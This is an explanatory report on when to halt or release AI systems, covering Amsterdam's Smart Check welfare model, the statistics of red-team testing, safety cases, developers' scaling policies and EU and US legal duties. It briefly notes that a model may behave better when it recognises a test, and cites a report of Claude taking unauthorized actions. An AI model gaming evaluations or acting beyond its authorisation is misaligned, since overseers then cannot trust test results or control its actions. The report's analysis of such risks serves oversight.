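Amsterdam gave its code and several versions of the model to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The results appear in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and in a technical account, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The figures are less reliable because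 the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results when it ran them again.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal broke. The national government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. It resigned over the affair in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, and payments may stop during an investigation. They found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city forecast that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

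### What the model learned from

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background. A score above 0.56 flagged an application for the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and a third person outside the department decided on the benefit. The model therefore did not reject applications itself, but it influenced which applicants were investigated.

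The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, an imperfect record of who had made mistakes because it covered only people whom somebody had already chosen to investigate. If caseworkers had looked harder at applicants with several addresses, the files would contain more errors by those applicants, even if they made no more errors than others. The city also admitted that its label, "investigation worthy", was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

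### Four measures of fairness

To test for bias, the city compared how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups, meaning that it selected an application that did not warrant investigation. Lighthouse Reports gives percentages for the original model, which convert to these counts:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, investigation warranted | 354 | 209 |
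| Flagged, investigation not warranted | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, investigation warranted | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, investigation not warranted | 226 | 393 |

Four common measures of fairness use the same counts and disagree about the result:

| Measure | Calculation for non-Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (354 + 177) / 1,000 | 53% | 35% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 177 / 1,000 | 17.7% | 13.7% |
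| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 177 / (177 + 226) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 177 / (354 + 177) | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the fourth, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it saw needless investigations as the harm and reasoned that each group should bear the same amount of it. The measure is also practical, since the city only has to follow up the applications that the model flags. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order.

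The model could have met the city's fairness measure and still been unfair to the people the measure was meant to protect. In these figures, 40% of non-Dutch applications and 53% of Dutch ones needed no investigation. If the city had brought the false positive share down to 13.7% for both groups, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged (13.7 / 40.3), compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

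### The first bias test and the correction

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

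The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The team knew that the project would end if they could not correct the model, so they reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. In an invented example, 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 50 of 100 Western cases have the label "investigation worthy". Counting each of the 60 as 0.92 of a case and each of the 50 as 1.1 gives both groups a total of about 55. Among the cases without that label, non-Western ones count for more and Western ones for less. The model is then less likely to treat a feature that is common among non-Western applicants as a warning sign.

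Reweighting removed most of the gap by nationality, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists. But the team had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, fared worse after the correction, and the city had not checked for this. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew.

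Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes. A team can test some of these combinations, but each division leaves fewer people in the group, which makes the result less certain.

### What happened in the live pilot

The pilot ran from spring to August 2023 (accounts of the start date differ) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

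Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the share that were warranted barely changed from the caseworkers' level. But the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, summarises the official evaluation as finding that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives. Both accounts can't be true of the same comparison. If investigations rise from 100 to 130 and half are unwarranted each time, false positives rise from 50 to 65.

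The pilot's design may explain the disagreement. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so there were no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but that may mean the employee who checked the applications it flagged. If the baseline came from earlier applicants, a change in who applied could look like a change in performance. The journalists' account is better supported, since they had the pilot's counts broken down by group and the city's summary gives no numbers.

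The bias had also changed direction and now followed the caseworkers' pattern. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

The official evaluation called the bias analysis inconclusive, which is plausible. Assuming equal numbers of men and women among the 1,600 applicants, a 22% gap between them would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if the model had wrongly flagged more than 300 people, about a fifth of all applicants. At the caseworkers' old rate of 7%, it would have flagged 112 people in total, rightly or wrongly. It evidently flagged more than that, but the gap could still have been partly due to chance.

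### How a correction can fail on new applicants

Part of the failure arose because a model trained on files where half the cases are problematic will flag too many people when problems are rare. Suppose a model catches 60% of the applications that need investigation and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. Among 1,000 files of which half need investigation, it makes 300 correct flags and 150 wrong ones, so 67% of its flags are correct. Among 1,000 new applications of which 100 need investigation, the same model makes 60 correct flags and 270 wrong ones, so only 18% are correct.

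Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the 0.56 threshold. Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The correction may have fitted a pattern in the old files that did not hold among new applicants.

In this invented example, the model uses two warning signs (several addresses and unusual assets), and no applicant has both. The correction halves the number of people wrongly flagged because of their addresses.

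| Wrongly flagged, per 100 people | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Old files, before correction | 12 for addresses + 4 for assets = 16 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Old files, after correction | 6 + 4 = 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| New applicants, after correction | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 8 = 11 |

In the old files, having several addresses was three times as common among the non-Dutch people whom the model wrongly flagged as among their Dutch counterparts, so halving its effect balanced the groups. Among the new applicants, it is equally common in both groups, so the correction now makes up for a difference that no longer exists. The bias from assets remains.

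A silent run would have been a safer way to find this out. Caseworkers would have screened every new application as before while the model scored the same ones in the background, and experts would have checked a sample of both sets of flags. That would have compared the model directly with caseworkers, and nobody would have faced an investigation because of an untested correction.

### Who ended it, and on what grounds

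The city had set four goals for the pilot: to detect unlawful applications more effectively, reduce the proportion of false positives, reduce bias and make decisions easier to explain. The goals as listed on openresearch.amsterdam have no thresholds, such as how much bias would be too much, so they are not a complete criterion for when to stop.

The decision went to Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs. In early November 2023, de Zwart formally recommended ending the project because its usefulness did not justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Late that month, Groot Wassink told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. He later added a political reason, saying that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with an algorithm that "contained enormous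 bias". Council members endorsed the decision the following April.

Unlike the Home Office, which has kept its asylum summaries in use, Amsterdam required proof that its system was fair. But no test can prove this with certainty. Even if the model had wrongly flagged exactly 5% of both men and women, a sample of 1,600 could have ruled out only gaps larger than about 50%. De Koning's team wanted 12 more months, which at the pilot's pace might have added 5,000 applications. That might have ruled out gaps larger than about 25%, but not a bias of 14%, the size the first test found against men.

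The stronger reason to stop was that the pilot had shown no clear benefit. By the journalists' figures, Smart Check did not greatly reduce the number of needless investigations. If it had, a city might have accepted some uncertainty about bias.

The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. If the forecast savings had been real, the system would have paid for itself in under three months.

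### Back to the caseworkers

Caseworkers resumed the screening, with the bias the city had measured in 2022. Because of this, Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the withdrawal "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

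A 2024 draft letter from the municipality, Gemeente Amsterdam, to the council lists the safeguards in the human process. A second person checks each decision, staff do not ask about religion or origin, and they can take a course on working without prejudice. None of these safeguards measures whether caseworkers wrongly flag one group more than another. Complaints are unlikely to reveal it either, because applicants can't see how the city treated everyone else. From 2021 to 2023, the department received 301 complaints about how it treated people. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their subject.

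Berkers and Chen's objection is a good argument for evaluating the caseworkers, but a weak one for keeping the model. The model's flags were no more accurate than the caseworkers', and it showed the same kind of bias in the pilot.

The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project from the start. After the city presented the plan in late 2021, the designers responded to the council by dropping some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 the council advised ending the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data this way was disproportionate, an objection that better test results would not have answered. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. In response to the finding about biased caseworkers, Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member,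 said the council had always maintained that the existing process discriminated.

Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, had hoped to show that Amsterdam could "do good" and "do fair". After the pilot, he ruled out using AI to assess welfare applicants again.

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, studied such methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Weerts (2026) writes in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* that fairness measures can never replace the legal test for discrimination, because a court also asks whether a difference in treatment has a legitimate aim and whether a less intrusive method would do. In an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts also criticised training a model to meet a numerical target, since there are countless ways to equalise a number and many miss the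 reason for wanting equality. Weerts still thinks a properly built system could work in some cases, but doubts it would be worth the expense.

### Why Amsterdam could stop, and what happened elsewhere

Amsterdam could withdraw Smart Check easily because the city did not yet depend on it. The pilot had an end date, caseworkers could resume screening at once, and the city had spent a modest amount of money. The city had also measured results by group, so it found the bias within months. The final decision belonged to an elected official who would have to defend the system in public, not to the team that built it.

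Other governments stopped similar systems at a later stage and under outside pressure. Rotterdam, which used a risk model on welfare recipients, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The city suspended the model after journalists found bias against women, parents and people who were not native speakers of Dutch. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) examines the February 2020 ruling in which a court halted SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. The court based its ruling on privacy, so the decision did not depend on an error rate.

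In France, campaigners have gone to court over the welfare authority's risk model, which they say discriminates against disabled people and people on low incomes. The authority confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. It therefore had no results like the ones that led Amsterdam to stop its pilot.

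## Frontier AI developers: deciding on release when dangerous failures are rare

Amsterdam could see what was wrong with Smart Check after about 1,600 applications because the model wrongly flagged so many people. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also have to consider failures that may happen once in 10,000 attempts or less often when they decide on release, such as a model giving someone real help with a biological weapon. They can't wait for such a failure to appear in use, because the user would keep what they had learned even if the developer rolled the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

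### What a clean test rules out

As with the steps of the leave application, a model that fails each test independently with probability *p* passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

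*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To bring that limit down to 0.01%, a developer needs 30,000 clean tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that passes all 520 could still fail once in 174 attempts. Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass every test by luck:

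| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 37% | Almost never |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, so it would usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts. The public would probably find it, because 50,000 independent attempts have a 99% chance of causing at least one such failure.

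### A threshold based on the cost of being wrong

The 95% level is a convention that takes no account of how bad the failure is. Kaur replaces it with a threshold based on the cost of each possible mistake. The developer compares two possibilities: the model is unsafe and fails at rate *p*, or it is acceptable and fails at some lower rate. The calculation needs two judgements:

- *L*, the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one
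- *O*₀, the odds before testing that the model is unsafe

Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if, after the test, the odds that it is unsafe are no more than 1/*L*. A test result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result from an unsafe model divided by its probability from an acceptable one. The result therefore justifies release only if the likelihood ratio is no higher than

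τ = 1/(*L* · *O*₀).

If an unsafe release costs 100 times as much as a needless delay, and the two possibilities start out equally likely, τ is 0.01. A clean result must then be at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. The number of clean tests this takes depends on what "acceptable" means:

| Failure rate of an unsafe model | Tests needed if an acceptable model fails half as often (Kaur) | Tests needed if an acceptable model never fails |
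|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 46,050 |

If an acceptable model never fails, the developer only needs enough tests that an unsafe model would pass them all no more than 1% of the time. For an unsafe model that fails 1% of tests, that takes 459 tests, because 0.99^459 is just under 0.01. If an acceptable model also fails sometimes, passing every test is weaker evidence that a model is acceptable, and the developer needs about twice as many tests.

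Kaur's assumption suits fairly common, moderate harms such as insulting language, where halving the rate is real progress. It is a poor fit for help with weapons, because few people would accept a model that gives such help half as often as an unsafe one.

The assumption also makes it a mistake to require zero failures. A model that fails 0.5% of the time would pass 915 tests in a row only about 1% of the time, so this rule would block nearly every acceptable model. A larger set of tests that allows some failures works better. With 5,000 tests, the same threshold permits up to 29 failures. An acceptable model would stay within that limit about 82% of the time, and an unsafe one less than 1% of the time.

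The rarity of a failure affects the required sample size far more than how much harm it does. Raising *L* from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of tests from 915 to 1,372, whereas making the failure ten times rarer increases it from 915 to 9,204. When failures are rare, observing one also changes the odds that a model is unsafe much more than a clean test does. If an unsafe model fails 0.01% of the time and an acceptable model fails half as often, 520 clean tests lower the odds that the model is unsafe by less than 3%, but a single failure among the 520 nearly doubles them.

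The developer's interests can influence both judgements. The developer loses sales during a delay but bears only part of the harm from an unsafe release, so its *L* may be much lower than the public's. Kaur asks developers to publish *L* and *O*₀ with their results and to register their decision criteria in advance.

### Related tests and determined attackers

These sample sizes assume independent tests, but test writers often produce a family of many versions of one prompt, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A set of 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and a developer that needed 915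 independent prompts would have to run about 3,100.

When a model answers each test prompt several times, the number of prompts that led to a harmful response does not show how often responses are harmful, which is the rate that matters to users. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts. According to Kaur, the model had answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 responses, but Anthropic did not report how many of those were harmful.

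Attackers also don't choose their prompts at random. A model that passes tests on one kind of prompt may still fail often on another, unless there is a reason to expect similar behaviour. Kaur found that two public test sets differed clearly from 9,089 real user queries. This comparison doesn't show whether the test sets resemble real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, in which case more tests of the same kind would add little.

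Skilled testers who search for failures can produce much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur counts each search as one test, however many prompts it contains, because the tester chooses each prompt based on the earlier replies. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often a search finds a failure in an unsafe model than in an acceptable one.

In Kaur's invented figures, one kind of search succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. Three independent searches that find nothing would then be enough to meet a threshold of 0.01. If the search also succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable models, the developer would need 12. A high success rate for attacks doesn't show that a test can distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones. To measure that, testers have to try the same search on a model known to have the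 dangerous capability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the results.

### How a safety case supports a release

Test results alone don't justify a release. The developer also has to explain why they apply to real use, and a safety case is the document that sets out this explanation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is a test result or other established fact, and an argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

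An invented safety case for a model with a misuse filter might include these entries:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An attempt to get serious help with a biological weapon succeeds less than once in 100,000 times |
| Argument | An attempt succeeds only if the model gives the help and the filter then misses it |
| Evidence about the model | With the filter off, the model gave no serious help in 3,000 independent attempts, so its failure rate is probably below 0.1% |
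| Evidence about the filter | The filter caught all of 300 independent harmful answers, so it probably misses fewer than 1% |

Multiplying the two limits gives 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Supporting the same limit by testing the model and filter together would take about 300,000 attempts without a failure, so multiplying saves a great deal of testing. But the multiplication is valid only if the filter catches the answers this model would give under attack as reliably as it caught the 300 in the test. If the attempts that get past the model also get past the filter, the filter adds nothing and the limit returns to 0.1%. The developer should therefore also have testers search for failures in the complete system.

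The safety case would need further claims, for example that nobody can steal the model and run it without the filter. It would also need a rule for when to reopen the case. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers traditionally write safety cases for systems built to a specification, while AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it.

The simplest safety case is that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm. That argument becomes harder to make as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Once a developer can no longer rule out the ability, it has to show that its safeguards work, which requires evidence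 about rare failures.

### What triggers safeguards or a halt, and who decides

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, when OpenAI reduced its capability levels to two, High and Critical. The Google DeepMind column below describes the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

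| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capabilities such as giving people with basic technical training significant help with a biological or chemical weapon | High: could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: could open unprecedented new ones | "Critical capability levels", with early-warning tests to show when a model is getting close |
| Response | Stronger safeguards and regular public Risk Reports; a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | A safety case before general release |
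| Decision-maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |

Most of the triggers are descriptions that someone has to interpret. A model meets Anthropic's most numerical trigger if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the rate of AI progress. Anthropic revised this trigger in April and July 2026 and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

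The required level of evidence is even vaguer. For weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it sets no maximum probability. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't. To prevent models from helping with novel weapons, it recommends safeguards that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to defeat reliably. In its own plan, Anthropic promises only protections "at least as strong" as those it already uses for simpler weapons, though it would apply them to more uses.

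OpenAI's framework has a similar gap. OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because it does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. The critique also says that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

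Developers have a reasonable case for some vagueness. In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise alarms too early. But a developer can keep its choice of tests open and still commit to a level of evidence. For example, it could promise to release a model only if at least five independent teams found no serious failure, and each team had previously found one in a model known to be dangerous.

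**Commitments to halt have become weaker.** Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation. Since the rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay in two main situations, both of which concern models that could automate AI research:

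- Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Anthropic remains free to pause at other times, but argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. Similarly, Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a comparable one.

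A rival's release can reduce the benefit of a delay, since people who want to misuse a model could use the rival's instead. But the two models may not be equally useful to them, and a second release gives them another model whose safeguards they can try to defeat. Developers also know little about one another's unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its two situations apply.

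In every case, the company that wants to sell the model also decides whether to release it. If comparisons with rivals play a major role in Anthropic's decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee it, must also approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must get an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers models that could automate AI research and leaves out important information. The reviewers may publish their criticism, but the policy gives them no power to block a release.

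### Release decisions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to use in securing their own software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The restriction was still a sensible precaution, because it limited how many people could search for failures in the safeguards and gave defenders some time.

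On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. In April the safety case could rest largely on Anthropic's choice of users, but from June it also depended on the system recognising dangerous requests from anyone.

OpenAI's Astra model reached the company's highest threshold, Critical, in August, while still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" that the model has Critical hacking ability. iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on the model. OpenAI therefore acted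 before anyone had proved the danger, as the stricter of the two stop rules for the Home Office's summaries would also require.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework meant to govern such a model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Crossing the threshold led to a pause and stronger safeguards, but versions of Astra are now in public use.

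Both companies have also had to stop models before release. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI described a mechanism in November that stops the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an instruction.

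### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. He said this was because it had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests and answers, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

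Amodei separately announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. CyberScoop describes this as a delay to the model's release, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) both report that it applies to training. Anthropic wants the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model follows its users' intentions and human values). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

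The release pause is a clear case of a developer holding back products because its safeguards were too weak. The pause's commercial cost is uncertain. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of the sales it may lose.

Critics doubt that Anthropic's standard is high enough. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for that purpose, but Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation.

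Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can lead others to adopt safer practices, although he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy is a bad trade-off if the standard the others are copying is still "woefully inadequate".

Anthropic could answer part of this criticism by publishing its conditions for ending the release pause. It could state the highest miss rate it will accept from its classifiers, how many independent searches the classifiers must withstand, and who will check the results. According to CyberScoop, evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture already work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models, so they could check the results.

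## Legal duties to test, disclose limits and stop use in the EU and the US government

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own release rules and can change them. The EU and the US government have made it compulsory to test some AI systems and to stop using them in some circumstances. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, covers companies and public bodies that develop or use "high-risk" AI in the EU. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum usually known as M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. It does not regulate private companies' use of AI.

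Both sets of rules cover software that screens job applicants. In a hypothetical example, a developer sells a tool that scores each application from 0 to 100 and rejects those below 60, so recruiters read only the rest.

### The EU's duties, from the first test to a recall

The EU AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. A developer can claim an exemption for a system that does not materially influence decisions, unless the system profiles people, as this tool does when it scores their careers.

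Under Article 9, the developer must look for foreseeable risks and, before selling the tool, test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. This developer sets a limit of 5% on the share of rejected applicants who met the job's minimum requirements. The measured share is 4.6%, so the tool passes. Article 9 would also have allowed a limit of 10% if the developer could defend it as appropriate.

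Article 13 requires the developer's instructions to tell the deployer how accurate the tool is, how the developer measured this, and which known or foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate or threaten people's rights. Because the duty covers foreseeable circumstances, a developer can't avoid it by leaving an obvious group out of the test. The instructions for this tool should give the 4.6% figure and warn that only 2% of the rejected applicants in the test had taken a career break of more than a year.

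Article 14 requires developers to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, overrule its results and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the tool's life and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults.

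Under Article 20, a developer with reason to think that a system already in use breaks the Act must immediately correct it, disable it, withdraw it (halt further supply) or recall it from customers. The developer must also inform distributors and deployers. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

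The deployer therefore needs much less evidence than proof of harm, so Article 26 is closer to the stricter of the two stop rules for the Home Office's summaries. The Act is less clear about how much harm is needed. It borrows its definition of risk from EU product safety law, under which a danger counts only if it goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. An employer could believe that 8% of its tool's rejections are wrong and still argue that this is acceptable.

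### The delay to December 2027 and the late standards

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, from 2 December 2027, and to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates from 2 August 2028.

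Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that a grace period also covers systems already on the market when the duties begin. The duties apply to these systems only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate final deadline. A developer that starts selling the recruitment tool to private employers in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, and would have a reason to avoid major improvements.

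Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. A developer that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding duty in the Act, which matters when the duty is as vague as "appropriate" accuracy. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards in 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation in October 2025. Because the standards must cover uses as different as border control and job screening, they will probably specify how to choose and report a measure but let developers decide what result is acceptable.

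### What M-25-21 requires of US agencies

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to employment. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud, so an American version of Amsterdam's Smart Check would be presumed high-impact.

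Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. If the vendor won't give access to the model's internals, the agency can test it by sending it queries, as Verify AI did with the road safety chatbot. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer affected people a human review and an appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. The memorandum encourages agencies to record the known limitations of AI bought from a vendor, but does not require it.

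The memorandum contains two duties to stop. An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that lacks the minimum practices. It must also have a plan to discontinue a system that is not "performing at an appropriate level", and must stop using the system if proper risk mitigation is impossible. An outsider can check the first duty from the paperwork, as NHS England could check whether scribe suppliers had their safety documents, but the memorandum never defines the "appropriate level" on which the second duty depends.

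Agencies have three lawful ways to avoid some or all of the practices:

- An official can determine in writing that a presumed high-impact use does not meet the definition.
- The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".
- A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt, if the chief AI officer certifies it.

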